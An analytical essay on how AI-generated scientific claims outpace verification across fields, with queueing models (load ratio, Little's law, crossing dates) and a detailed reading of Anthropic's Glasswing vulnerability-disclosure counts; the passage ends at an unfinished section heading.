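# Where Unverified AI-Generated Scientific Findings Will Pile Up First

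## What counts as an unverified finding, and how does each field check one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write mathematical proofs, report security flaws in software, predict new materials, suggest drugs and run statistical studies. Much of this output consists of new claims, some of them false. Each field checks claims in its own way. Mathematicians check the proof, chemists try to make the material, and doctors run a trial. These checks take time, money and expert attention. In most fields, AI has reduced the resources needed to make a claim far more than those needed to check one, and unverified claims accumulate where this happens.

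### Findings, candidates, backlog and idle stock

A *finding* is a claim, true or false, that someone offers as new knowledge, such as a theorem, a software flaw, a stable material, a drug effect, or a regularity in how people behave. A *candidate* is a finding as the AI system first produces it, before any check. Everyday usage blurs the two. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that in drug discovery and materials science, "discovery" often means only that someone has proposed a promising compound.

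*Verification* is the check that a field accepts as settling whether a finding is correct. *Screening* is a less demanding, partial check that discards some candidates beforehand. A computer simulation can rule out crystals that would fall apart, but chemists don't take a good simulation as proof that a crystal exists. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, describes this in terms of what the evidence entitles a person to assert. A researcher with a model's prediction, even one with a high confidence score, can say that the model supports the candidate, but needs further evidence to say that the material exists or that the drug works.

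Most of the confusion about "backlogs" comes from mixing up unchecked findings that a decision depends on with those that no decision depends on. Suppose a model lists ten thousand crystals that should be stable, and a laboratory plans to make three that might suit a battery. No decision depends on the other 9,997, so their number could double without delaying anyone.

Suppose an AI system reports a possible security flaw in a piece of free software. The volunteer who maintains the software has to find out whether the flaw is real, because if it is, attackers can use it. The maintainer also has a deadline. Anthropic, an AI company that searches open-source software with its Claude models, aims to publish the details after 90 days or once a fix is out, whichever comes first, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026). If the maintainer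 does not answer within 30 days, the company aims to take the report to an outside coordinator.

The bug report and the three battery crystals belong to the *backlog*, the findings that someone intends or needs to have verified but that nobody has verified yet. The other 9,997 crystals are *idle stock*, candidates that nobody plans to check. Ten thousand bug reports, by contrast, would each create work for somebody, which is why Anthropic also undertakes to agree on a pace with a project before sending it findings in bulk. A large count of AI output therefore shows very little about how long anyone is waiting for verification. A crystal moves from the idle stock to the backlog when a laboratory decides it wants that crystal.

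### From candidate to use

An AI model might read the source code of a program that opens image files and hypothesize that a file with a false length in its header will make the program write past the end of its memory. At this point the suspected flaw is a candidate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary to a public record of the flaws its models find, uses "candidate" the same way, for every distinct crash or suspected flaw "before any triage".

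Next, a script screens the candidate by building the malformed file, feeding it to the program and recording whether the program crashes. If it doesn't crash, the candidate usually goes no further.

Verification takes a person who knows the code, because a crash alone does not show a security problem. Under Anthropic's policy, a human security researcher has generally confirmed a finding before the company reports it. The maintainer then checks it again. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, makes the vendor or coordinator who receives a report responsible for validating it and ranking it against the others.

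If the maintainer agrees that the flaw is real, the finding is accepted, and the maintainer writes and tests a patch and publishes a notice. Use begins when the people who run the program install the patch. Installation takes time, so Anthropic generally withholds the full technical details for 45 days after a patch appears.

A finding can stall at any of these points. A confirmed flaw without a patch has left the verification backlog, but the people who run the program are no safer. In an update on the flaws its Mythos Preview model had found, Anthropic wrote that human capacity was now the bottleneck. It was describing several queues, for triage (which in security work includes confirming that a report is real), for reporting, and for designing and deploying patches.

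Fields accept findings in different ways. In medicine, a regulator formally approves or refuses a drug after the final trials. Mathematics has no such official decision. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that a theorem becomes reliable because many people read it, doubt it, simplify it and use it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) apply this argument to machine-made proofs in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. On that view, a proof can be valid for years before anyone relies on it. In every field, people also use findings that nobody has verified.

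### Correct, new and important

A finding can pass its check and still add nothing, as when a machine correctly proves a theorem that has been in textbooks since the 1970s. Anthropic's true-positive rate, the share of checked candidates that prove to be real, includes duplicates and findings marked "won't fix", which are real flaws that the maintainer has decided to leave alone. In November 2026 the company lowered three of its published totals, mostly because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its own other findings.

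Research assessors also separate these qualities. The United Kingdom's national assessment of university research scores originality, significance and rigour, according to the University of Northampton's *REF2029 Contribution to Knowledge and Understanding*. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, distinguishes novelty, significance and validity, and argues that validity often takes the most labor. A reviewer can form a first opinion on whether a paper is new or interesting from the abstract and one figure. Finding out whether it is right means tracing each claim back through the evidence, methods and assumptions, including unstated ones. Ma grants that judging novelty and significance also takes more work as the volume grows. From here on, "verified" refers only to correctness.

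### What settles a finding in six fields

The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates of how long it takes to check one finding, excluding the wait before someone starts.

| Field | What AI systems produce | Check that settles it | Who or what does the check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Reports of possible security flaws | Triggering the flaw and confirming that it matters | A test program, then a security researcher or the maintainer | Minutes for the test, days to weeks for the person |
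| Mathematics | Proofs | Checking every step, and reading whether the statement is the intended one | A proof checker for the steps, an expert for the statement | Minutes for the machine, days to months for the expert |
| Materials | Predicted crystals and compounds | Making the material and measuring it | Chemists, sometimes with robots | Weeks to months |
| Biology | Predicted structures, hypotheses about genes and mechanisms | Laboratory experiments | Bench scientists | Weeks to years |
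| Medicine | Drug candidates, new uses for existing drugs | Randomized clinical trials | Trial doctors and patients, then a regulator | Years |
| Social science | Statistical claims about people and institutions | Replication with new data | A second research team | Months to years |

Mathematics differs from other fields because a proof checker can reject every invalid proof of the statement it receives. One such checker is Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI discovery, treats this as the ideal case, with a false-positive rate of zero relative to the formal statement. It contrasts Lean with laboratory tests and simulations, which miss some true candidates and pass some false ones, and with hypotheses whose tests would take years or need instruments that do not exist yet. Someone still has to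 judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended by the question, and Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over that judgment.

Other fields cannot simply borrow the method. Mathematics is the only field that derives its theories from axioms fixed in advance, as *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) points out. The natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms; Cornelio and colleagues give the example of quantum mechanics and gravity, which are not compatible. Many of the rules for accepting an empirical result are also unwritten, such as those on units, sampling assumptions and the threshold for significance, and a checking program that lacks these rules cannot detect when a study breaks them.

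*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks the available checks by how hard it is for the system under test to pass without being right. Formal proof ranks first, followed by tests that a computer can execute, physical experiments or simulators, the tracing of claims to cited sources, learned scoring models, human experts, signals passed between AI agents, and the model's own opinion. Human experts rank below software tests because the ranking measures independence. A persuasive but wrong argument can mislead an expert but can't change a test's output, though a test covers only the inputs someone tried. The ranking is awkward for judging backlogs because it puts simulators and physical experiments on the same level. Simulating a crystal takes a computer and counts as screening, while making the crystal takes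 a laboratory, which is where the backlog forms.

The same survey explains why a confidence score cannot replace a check. Programs that predict protein structures attach a confidence value to each part of the molecule. The value is the model's estimate of its own reliability, based on cases like those in its training data, and users cannot tell from it when a new protein falls outside that range. Using more models does not help much either. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), an essay on scientific judgment, argues that agreement among AI models is not independent verification.

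*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes verification in the natural sciences as slow, partial and dependent on interpretation. For example, an instrument returns a pattern, and someone has to decide which compound it belongs to. Cornelio and colleagues note that biology's theories depend more on context than those of physics, so biologists can less often rule out a hypothesis by calculation and more often have to do the experiment by hand.

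In medicine, checking whether a drug works requires a clinical trial. A reviewer can confirm that an AI system's reasoning for why a drug should work is coherent and that the studies it cites are real, but neither check shows what will happen to patients. Trials run in phases, from small safety studies, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says enroll 20 to 100 people, up to large comparisons. The largest phase before approval lasts one to four years, according to the University of North Carolina (UNC), and the whole path from early development to approval can take up to ten years, according to the Merck Manual.

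### Reproduction and replication

Checking a study that rests on data can mean either of two things, which take different amounts of work. *Reproduction* reruns the same data and code to see whether the same numbers come out, while *replication* collects new data to test the same claim. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a National Academies report requested by the US Congress, defines the terms this way, but fields use them in opposite ways. In 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, adopted terms that used "replicability" for work that reuses the original material.

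The National Academies separate four questions about a finding: whether the data and analysis are open enough for anyone to check, whether they support the result when someone does check, whether the result appears again in a new study of the same setting, and whether it appears in other settings. Reproduction covers the first two and requires a computer and the original files. Replication answers the third and requires new participants, new measurements and funding. A result can be reproduced perfectly and still be false, because rerunning the code repeats any flaw in the sample.

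Findings are easy to reproduce only when the necessary files are available. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 AI systems that carry out research, most of them in computing, and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. These figures are among the survey's more reliable ones, because its coders agreed more about what each project had released than about other items.

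Replication rarely gives a plain yes or no. The National Academies' committee says the result may be best expressed as a degree, and that a replication can fail for innocent reasons, such as a real difference between two populations. It also prefers reviewing all the evidence on a question to repeating a single study once. According to the National Academies' summary of the report, research of this kind does not deliver certainty, and confirmatory work only makes a claim more or less likely to be true. "Verified" therefore has a sharp boundary in formal mathematics, but in social science the boundary is a convention, so a true-positive rate depends partly on where researchers agree to draw it.

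### What cheap generation changes

Researchers worried about unconfirmed results long before AI. In the 1960s, the psychologist Jacob Cohen surveyed articles to see whether the studies had enough statistical power to detect the effects they looked for. Biomedical researchers have worried about the validity of their results since at least the 1970s, and they responded with blinded experiments, trial registration and pooled analyses. According to the National Academies, scientists and engineers were publishing more than 2.29 million articles a year by 2016, far more than anyone could replicate.

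According to Ma, this was workable because a plausible paper was hard to produce. Writing one took expertise, data and months of labor, and that effort acted as a rough filter before peer review began. AI reduces the effort, so reviewers can no longer count on it to keep out most of the weak work. In October 2025 the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before it would post them, a change Ma links to how easily AI now writes papers with no new results.

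Kallel and El Louadi describe a second change, which concerns who can read the proofs. When only people could prove theorems, those who wrote proofs could also read them, so the supply of claims and readers grew together. A machine that writes proofs adds claims without adding readers. It also removes a check that used to be part of the work, because a mathematician who worked through a proof line by line would usually notice if the theorem stated the wrong thing.

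Ma doubts that better AI models will be enough to keep up with the checking. A stronger generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a stronger checker still has to work through them one at a time, and Ma thinks checking a complex claim is harder to spread over many machines than writing one. That seems right for long arguments in prose, at least with current tools, but it is wrong where the checker is an ordinary program, since anyone can run a thousand Lean checks on a thousand computers at once. Ma's conclusion holds most firmly where the check involves physical experiments or patients. Cory-Wright observes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review do not scale easily with the output of AI, and a faster model does little to shorten the years that trial doctors must follow their patients.

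The same influx of candidates can be harmless in one field and overwhelming in another. Ma's condition for a stable system is that the work needed to check one item, times the number of items arriving, stays within the community's capacity for checking. The load ratio is that workload divided by the capacity, and the backlog grows when the ratio is above 1.

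## How can one calculate when checking will fall behind?

### The load ratio

Calculating the load ratio takes three numbers. If *a* findings that need verification arrive each month, each takes *h* hours to check, and a field has *K* hours a month for checking, then

L = a·h / K

Suppose a team of software maintainers receives 60 reports a month, needs four hours to check each one, and has 200 hours a month for the job. Checking them all would take 240 hours, so L is 1.2. The team clears K/h = 50 reports a month, and the other ten join the backlog. After a year, 120 reports are waiting.

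Where experts do the checking, hours are a suitable unit for *h* and *K*. A laboratory might instead count furnace runs, and a hospital might count trial places, as long as *h* and *K* are in the same unit. If a check uses several resources, each has its own load ratio, and the highest ratio determines whether the backlog grows. For example, a laboratory with ten idle chemists and one overbooked X-ray machine should count machine hours.

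*K* is usually the hardest number to estimate, because few people check findings full time; most also have other work, such as writing code or teaching. But once checkers are overloaded, they clear K/h findings each month, so dividing arrivals by clearances gives L without any estimate of hours. For the maintainers, L is 60/50. This doesn't work when L is below 1, because a team that clears everything it receives would have the same monthly counts whether it used 30% of its time or 99%.

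Some findings have to wait even when L is below 1, because findings arrive in bunches. In the simplest textbook queue, with one checker and random arrival and checking times, the average wait before a check starts is L/(1 − L) times the length of an average check. The wait is therefore 4 times the length of an average check when L is 0.8, and 19 times when L is 0.95. The queue still empties from time to time at these loads, but it eventually stops emptying if L stays above 1.

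### How long a new finding waits

A report that reaches the maintainers at the end of the year has 120 others ahead of it. The team clears 50 a month, so the report waits 2.4 months. In general, the waiting time is the backlog divided by the clearance rate, if the checkers work in order of arrival and maintain their pace.

When a queue's size is steady, the average number of items waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait, or B = a·W. This is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) applies it to a wine cellar whose owner has about 160 bottles and buys about eight a month, but doesn't know when she drank each one. Dividing 160 by eight shows that a bottle stays in the cellar for 20 months on average.

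*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof of the law. The total time that all items spend waiting over some period, divided by the length of the period, is the average number waiting. The same total divided by the number of items is the average wait. The average number waiting therefore equals the average wait multiplied by the number of items per month, which is the arrival rate. The proof doesn't require steady arrivals or that checkers take the items in any particular order. The National Academies' *Are There 'Laws' of Manufacturing?* (1992) calls the law a mathematical tautology, though one with useful applications.

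Little's proof also covers a period that begins or ends with items still in the queue, but the result can then mislead. Over the maintainers' first year the backlog rises evenly from 0 to 120, so it averages 60. With 60 arrivals a month, the law gives an average wait of one month. That is correct for waiting done during the year, but it omits the time the 120 leftover reports still have to wait, and a report that arrives on the last day will wait 2.4 months. Little notes that even for a period that begins and ends with an empty queue, the law is exact only after the fact: "we are in the measurement business, not the forecasting business". Forecasting with the law requires a steady state, with arrivals and clearances in balance. While a backlog is growing, an average wait taken from past records will be too short as a forecast.

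### The crossing date

Checkers who keep up today may not keep up for long if arrivals are growing. Suppose arrivals grow at a constant rate *g*, and checking improves at a rate *s*, either because each check takes less time or because capacity grows. If the load ratio is L0 today, then after *t* months it is

L(t) = L0 · e^((g − s)t)

The backlog starts to build when L(t) reaches 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the time gives the crossing date:

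T = ln(1/L0) / (g − s)

Arrivals that double every six months grow at g = (ln 2)/6, or about 0.116 a month. If verification takes up 20% of capacity today and checking doesn't improve, T is 1.609/0.116, or about 14 months. If checking output doubles every 12 months, s is about 0.058 and T is about 28 months. The table gives more cases, all starting from L0 = 0.2 with arrivals doubling every six months.

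| Checking output doubles | Months until L reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| Never | 14 |
| Every 12 months | 28 |
| Every 9 months | 42 |
| Every 7 months | 98 |
| Every 6 months or faster | Never reaches 1 |

When *g* and *s* are close, small errors in either can change the forecast a lot. Changing the doubling time from nine months to seven shifts the date by more than four years. Errors in L0 matter much less. If checking does not improve, overestimating the hours per check by a factor of two shifts the date by only one doubling time, six months. Measuring the growth rates is therefore more useful than measuring the exact length of a check.

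For the same reason, a one-time improvement delays the point when checking falls behind by only a fixed amount. A tool that halves the checking time delays it by six months, and one that cuts the time tenfold delays it by 20 months. Preventing it requires checking to keep getting faster at the rate that arrivals grow.

Once findings arrive faster than they can be checked, the wait for checking grows quickly. If arrivals keep doubling every six months and checking capacity stays the same, a finding that arrives six months after that point waits 2.7 months, and one that arrives a year after it waits 14 months.

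Arrivals can't keep doubling forever, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and AI companies have limited computing power. The formula is therefore most reliable when L0 is already close to 1. If L0 is 0.001, arrivals would have to double ten times to reach capacity. At this pace, that would take five years of unbroken growth, and a forecaster would need a good reason to expect that.

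### Screening, and what an unchecked claim is worth

Raw AI output rarely goes straight to the experts. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 candidates a month, of which 2%, or 20, are real. A screen lets through 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, so 18 real and 49 false candidates reach verification. The chance that a survivor is real is 18/67, or about 27%. This is an application of Bayes' theorem:

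p′ = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Here *p* is the share of candidates that are real, *t* is the share of real candidates that pass the screen, *f* is the share of false candidates that pass, and *p′* is the share of passing candidates that are real.

An unscreened candidate is thus worth very little, and even a screen that sounds accurate leaves mostly false ones, because so many were false to begin with. At a 27% chance of being true, acting on a screened finding without a check does more good than harm on average only if the benefit from a true finding is more than 2.7 times the harm from a false one. That may well hold for trying a compound in a test tube, but hardly for giving it to patients.

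Verifying all 1,000 candidates at ten hours each would take 10,000 hours, or 500 for each real finding. Verifying only the 67 that survive the screen takes 670 hours, or about 37 for each real finding. However, the screen rejects two real findings, and the work of running it belongs in the load ratio if the people verifying the findings also run the screen.

If the AI system improves so that 20% of its candidates are real, the same screen passes 180 real and 40 false ones, and 82% of the survivors are real. The experts then have 220 findings to check instead of 67, more than three times as many, although the number of candidates hasn't changed. Each real finding takes only 12 hours of the experts' time, which is more efficient than before, but the queue can still grow. A rising true-positive rate therefore doesn't show that the experts are keeping up.

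### Triage and abandoned findings

When L stays above 1, some findings will go unchecked. Little points out that the law holds separately for each class of items, so urgent findings can move quickly while others wait longer. If ten of the maintainers' 60 monthly reports are urgent and the team clears those at once, it can clear only 40 of the other 50 each month. The backlog still reaches 120 after a year, but it now consists entirely of ordinary reports, and a new one waits three months instead of 2.4.

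Triage reduces the load only if somebody decides not to check some findings. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper on trust in AI-driven science, proposes using a mix of prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to choose which findings to skip. Running any such scheme also takes someone's time.

Findings also leave the queue without a decision. People who reported a flaw stop answering, and maintainers close old reports in bulk. If 5% of the maintainers' waiting reports drop out each month, the backlog stops growing at 200, because ten reports then drop out each month, as many as the team fails to clear. Someone looking only at the backlog's size would conclude that the team was keeping up, even though a sixth of all reports were never checked.

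In the long run, the share of findings that leave the queue unchecked is 1 − 1/L, where L is the load. That is half at a load of 2 and 90% at a load of 10. The dropout rate does not change this share, only the size at which the backlog levels off. Anyone measuring a backlog therefore needs to count the findings that left unchecked as well as those still waiting.

### Why a cheap check can produce the first backlog

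The field with the slowest checks will not necessarily fall behind first, because the load ratio also depends on how many findings arrive and how many hours experts have to check them. If a check takes two hours, 500 findings arrive each month, and experts have 800 hours a month, the load ratio is 1.25 and a backlog forms. In another field, a check takes 400 hours, but only three findings arrive each month and experts have 2,000 hours. The load ratio there is 0.6, so experts can keep up even though each check takes 200 times as long.

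We can expect more findings to enter the queue where checks take less time and money. A maintainer may well look at a bug report that takes two hours to check, whereas a compound that would need a clinical trial usually stays in the idle stock, outside the queue.

The other reason is how AI systems learn. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily people or programs can check the result. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts and gets a score for each one, so training is fastest where checks take seconds, can run on many attempts at once and are rarely wrong. If Wei is right, AI output will grow fastest in the fields that have quick checks.

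That causes trouble when the quick check settles only part of the question, as it often does. In software, an AI can be trained on a crash test that takes seconds, but a person still has to judge what the crash means. The AI then produces findings that pass the quick check, and people have to do the slower work. Wei does not draw this conclusion, and the law itself is a rule of thumb. Its main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. Wei acknowledges that hard-to-check benchmarks would be unlikely to become popular, so this is weaker evidence about hard-to-check tasks than it might seem.

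### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea of a verification bottleneck predates attempts to quantify it. Cornelio and colleagues suggest that verification may become the primary bottleneck in science, since AI proposes hypotheses quickly and experts still evaluate them slowly by hand. In the terms used here, *a* rises while *h* and *K* stay constant, so L must rise too, but the argument doesn't show whether L is anywhere near 1. If experts in a field currently use 1% of their checking capacity, arrivals can grow a hundredfold before anything has to wait. Cory-Wright, a co-author, repeats the argument in a shorter article, also without giving rates.

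Some of their examples show what a missing check can cost, not that checks were scarce. In 1999 NASA lost a $125 million Mars orbiter because thruster data in imperial units went into a calculation that required metric ones. Comparing the units would have taken very little work.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power grows, with the cost of verifying the result. The verification cost is the expert's wage multiplied by the delay before the true outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. Experience speeds up checking but also raises the wage. If wages rise faster than experience, the most experienced checkers cost more per finding even though they work faster.

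Catalini and colleagues' model differs from the load ratio mainly in what happens to findings that nobody has time to check, which would wait in a queue. In the model, firms have a budget for verifying each task, and they may use the output unverified if checking it would cost more than that. A field can therefore have no backlog either because its checkers keep up or because people have stopped asking for checks.

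The theory covers the whole economy and rests on assumptions about costs, with no measured checking times for any science. Verification is also scarce partly by definition. Once a machine can score a check, as with a software test, the model counts it as ordinary execution, so "verification" includes only the checks that still need people.

Their formula also doesn't separate the work a check takes from the time it lasts, as a forecaster should. A doctor who follows a patient for five years spends only part of that time on the patient. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* explains why the duration can be hard to shorten. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each depends on the last. A laboratory that buys more incubators can run more experiments at once, but each takes as long as before.

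When checks take a long time, many findings will be unverified at any moment, even if there is enough capacity to check them all. By Little's law, the number being checked would then equal the arrival rate times the minimum duration of a check. For example, if doctors started ten drug trials a month and each took eight years, 960 drugs would be in trials at any time. A forecaster should subtract this work in progress from the total number of unverified findings before concluding that checking has fallen behind.

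Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in the subject, calls his predictions educated guesses. He expects the limits to loosen over time, for example if researchers learn to do in cell cultures what now requires live animals, or if the clinical trial system improves. This implies a positive *s* in biology, but he doesn't estimate its size. On the supply side, he writes that more research talent could raise the rate of major discoveries in biological tools and techniques tenfold or more. If the capacity to check such discoveries stayed the same, their load would rise by the same factor.

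### Will AI systems do the checking as well?

If AI speeds up checking as much as it speeds up discovery, *s* will keep pace with *g* and the crossing will never come. This is plausible for machine-checked proofs, because capacity there grows with the number of computers. Cornelio and colleagues describe an extension of the idea to physics. AI-Descartes, which some of them helped build, fits formulas to data and then uses a theorem prover to measure how far each formula departs from what established theory implies. It works only where the theory can be written as axioms, and its developers limit it to particular kinds of problems in the physical sciences.

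When checking means reading and judging, the outcome depends on how good the AI checker is. *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that current AI finds only 21% of the errors in manuscripts. If half of a batch of manuscripts contain errors, and an AI checker catches 21% of the faulty ones without rejecting any sound ones, the share of sound manuscripts among those that pass rises only from 50% to 56%. A checker that caught 90% of the faulty ones would raise it to 91%. The paper's abstract doesn't name the model or the test behind the 21% figure, and AI systems have been improving quickly, so the figure is a poor guide to what the best ones can do now.

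Catalini and colleagues point out that if the AI that checks a claim has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote it, the two will tend to miss the same errors. Two independent checkers that each miss 20% of errors together miss only 4%, but any number of checkers with identical blind spots still miss 20%. A field could then report that it had verified nearly all its findings while the number of undetected errors rose. Catalini and colleagues only assume how much the blind spots of real systems overlap, so researchers would have to measure it.

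AI will most likely automate only part of checking. If it takes over nine-tenths of the work of each check, the human workload falls tenfold. With arrivals doubling every six months, the crossing formula shows that this postpones the point when checking falls behind by 20 months. After that, the remaining human work limits how much can be checked. The objection succeeds if the human work per check keeps shrinking as fast as arrivals grow, or if it disappears. That could happen in mathematics and parts of software. It is much harder to see how it could happen for experiments on cells or patients, although AI could help by choosing fewer and more informative experiments.

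### Do most findings need a check at all?

Another objection is that most findings don't matter enough to verify, so having many unchecked ones is no cause for concern. This is largely right, and the load ratio already leaves out the idle stock. Amodei estimates that there is perhaps one major discovery a year in biological tools and techniques, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. If value is that concentrated, checking a few findings well could secure most of it.

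Choosing which few candidates to verify is difficult. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each of 10,000 candidates would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, before verifying any of them. Screening by computer reduces this time but loses some real findings.

Whether the objection holds for a given field depends on what drives *a*. If a laboratory wants three new battery materials a month regardless of how many a model can list, then *a* stays at three, *g* is zero, and more predictions will not create a backlog. But people receive bug reports and journal submissions whether or not they asked for them, so *a* grows with AI output.

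## How large is the backlog in software?

Software has better records of its backlog than other fields, mainly because one AI company, Anthropic, publishes a running count of its own findings. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The published count covers these scans of open-source projects, many of which are maintained by volunteers.

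### Candidates, reports and patches

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, replied to 3,635 and released patches for 629. On 22 May, the dashboard had shown 23,019 candidates, 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the 164 days between those dates, each day on average, Anthropic's models added about 91 candidates, the company sent maintainers about 21 reports, and maintainers patched about three flaws.

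The averages hide a jump in discovery. An intermediate update to the dashboard showed 5,008 reviews on 26 August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Patrick Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) recorded 26,153 candidates and 421 patches from the same update. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

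| Average per day | 22 May to 26 August | 26 August to 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| New candidates | 33 | 174 |
| Reviews by outside firms | at most 34 | 20 |
| Patches | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The first review figure is an upper limit because in May Anthropic reported the number of reviews only for candidates that its model rated high or critical. Even so, discovery rose about fivefold while patching stayed at around three a day, as one would expect if maintainers' time, rather than the supply of known flaws, limits patching.

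Much of the jump came in October. On 8 October, Anthropic reported more than 29,000 candidates, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By 2 November, the total had grown by almost 9,000, but only a few hundred more had been reviewed.

### How long a candidate waits

Anthropic has sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without review by the outside firms, often because the maintainers asked for everything. Subtracting these and the reviewed candidates from the total leaves 28,365 that nobody outside the company has looked at. The firms have averaged at most 28 reviews a day since May, and at that pace they would need about three years to review the rest. At their pace since late August, they would need almost four.

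Sending more reports directly to maintainers would shorten this queue but leave them to do the checking. Since May, candidates have arrived more than twice as fast as they have left, even counting direct reports as departures, so the load ratio is above 2. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send all its candidates to maintainers. Since then, the number of candidates has risen by 65%, and reports have slowed from about 27 a day to 21.

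Serious flaws probably wait much less than three years, because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings. In May, its model rated 27% of the candidates as high or critical. If that share still holds, there are now about 10,200 such candidates. If nearly all the firms' reviews went to them, fewer than 4,000 remain, or roughly six months of work. But serious candidates would also have been arriving at about 47 a day since August, more than twice the pace of review, so their queue would be growing too. The less serious candidates also count as backlog because they are on a list for human triage, though many may never be reviewed.

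Findings then wait in two more queues, one for reporting and one for repair. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates of flaws that maintainers already knew about, so fewer than that remain to be reported. Maintainers had not patched 4,458 of the flaws reported to them, which would take about four years at three patches a day.

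In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still inside the 90-day window that maintainers get, some projects patch flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers were overloaded. The 90-day window now explains less, because by November the 1,596 reports in the May count had been with maintainers for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in those reports, about 60% of the reports would have no known patch. Duplicates and unannounced patches make the exact share uncertain.

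### What the counts include

The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that maintainers had patched almost nothing and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release details. The company withholds them to protect users of unpatched software, as is normal in the industry, but outsiders therefore have to take most of the total on trust.

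Anthropic partly answers the objection with a public ledger. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. When the company later releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has changed the text. A match shows that the company had written the finding down by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real. Only 7,349 findings had entries in November.

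VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, while the dashboard lists 629 patches. Anthropic reveals findings only when their disclosure windows close, which may account for some of the difference. VulnCheck compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, most of which had never reached a maintainer, and calls the result a failure. It is fairer to compare fixes with the 5,087 reports, 12% of which maintainers have patched by the dashboard's count.

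VulnCheck found two ledger entries marked as duplicates in September and about 1,650 in November. Anthropic has removed such duplicates from its totals, so the figure of 21 reports a day excludes them. Maintainers may have received up to 6,700 reports including duplicates, which also take time to read. Duplicates become more likely the longer a finding waits. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

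The flaws also differ greatly in severity. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidates that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Maintainers are stricter still. In September, Garrity found that the model had put 91.5% of the findings rated by both it and the maintainers in the top two categories, while the maintainers had put 51.3% there. He suspects that better instructions from a security expert could narrow the gap.

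The best outside check on the 94.2% comes from curl, a program for transferring data that has billions of installations. In October its developers joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans projects at their request and leaves the triage to them. On 5 November they received 45 reports of vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. He adds that following the advice in the wrong report would have created the flaw it warned about.

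The 45 reports were 91% accurate if a true positive is any real defect, but 11% accurate if it must be a real vulnerability. A similar difference in definition may explain much of the dispute over Anthropic's rate, which includes real flaws outside what a project tries to protect against. The comparison isn't exact, because no outside firm had screened the curl reports and the curl team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Still, multiplying 37,966 by 94.2% would greatly overestimate the number of exploitable flaws. Anthropic's more careful estimate in May was that its scans had already found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws.

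### The maintainers' workload

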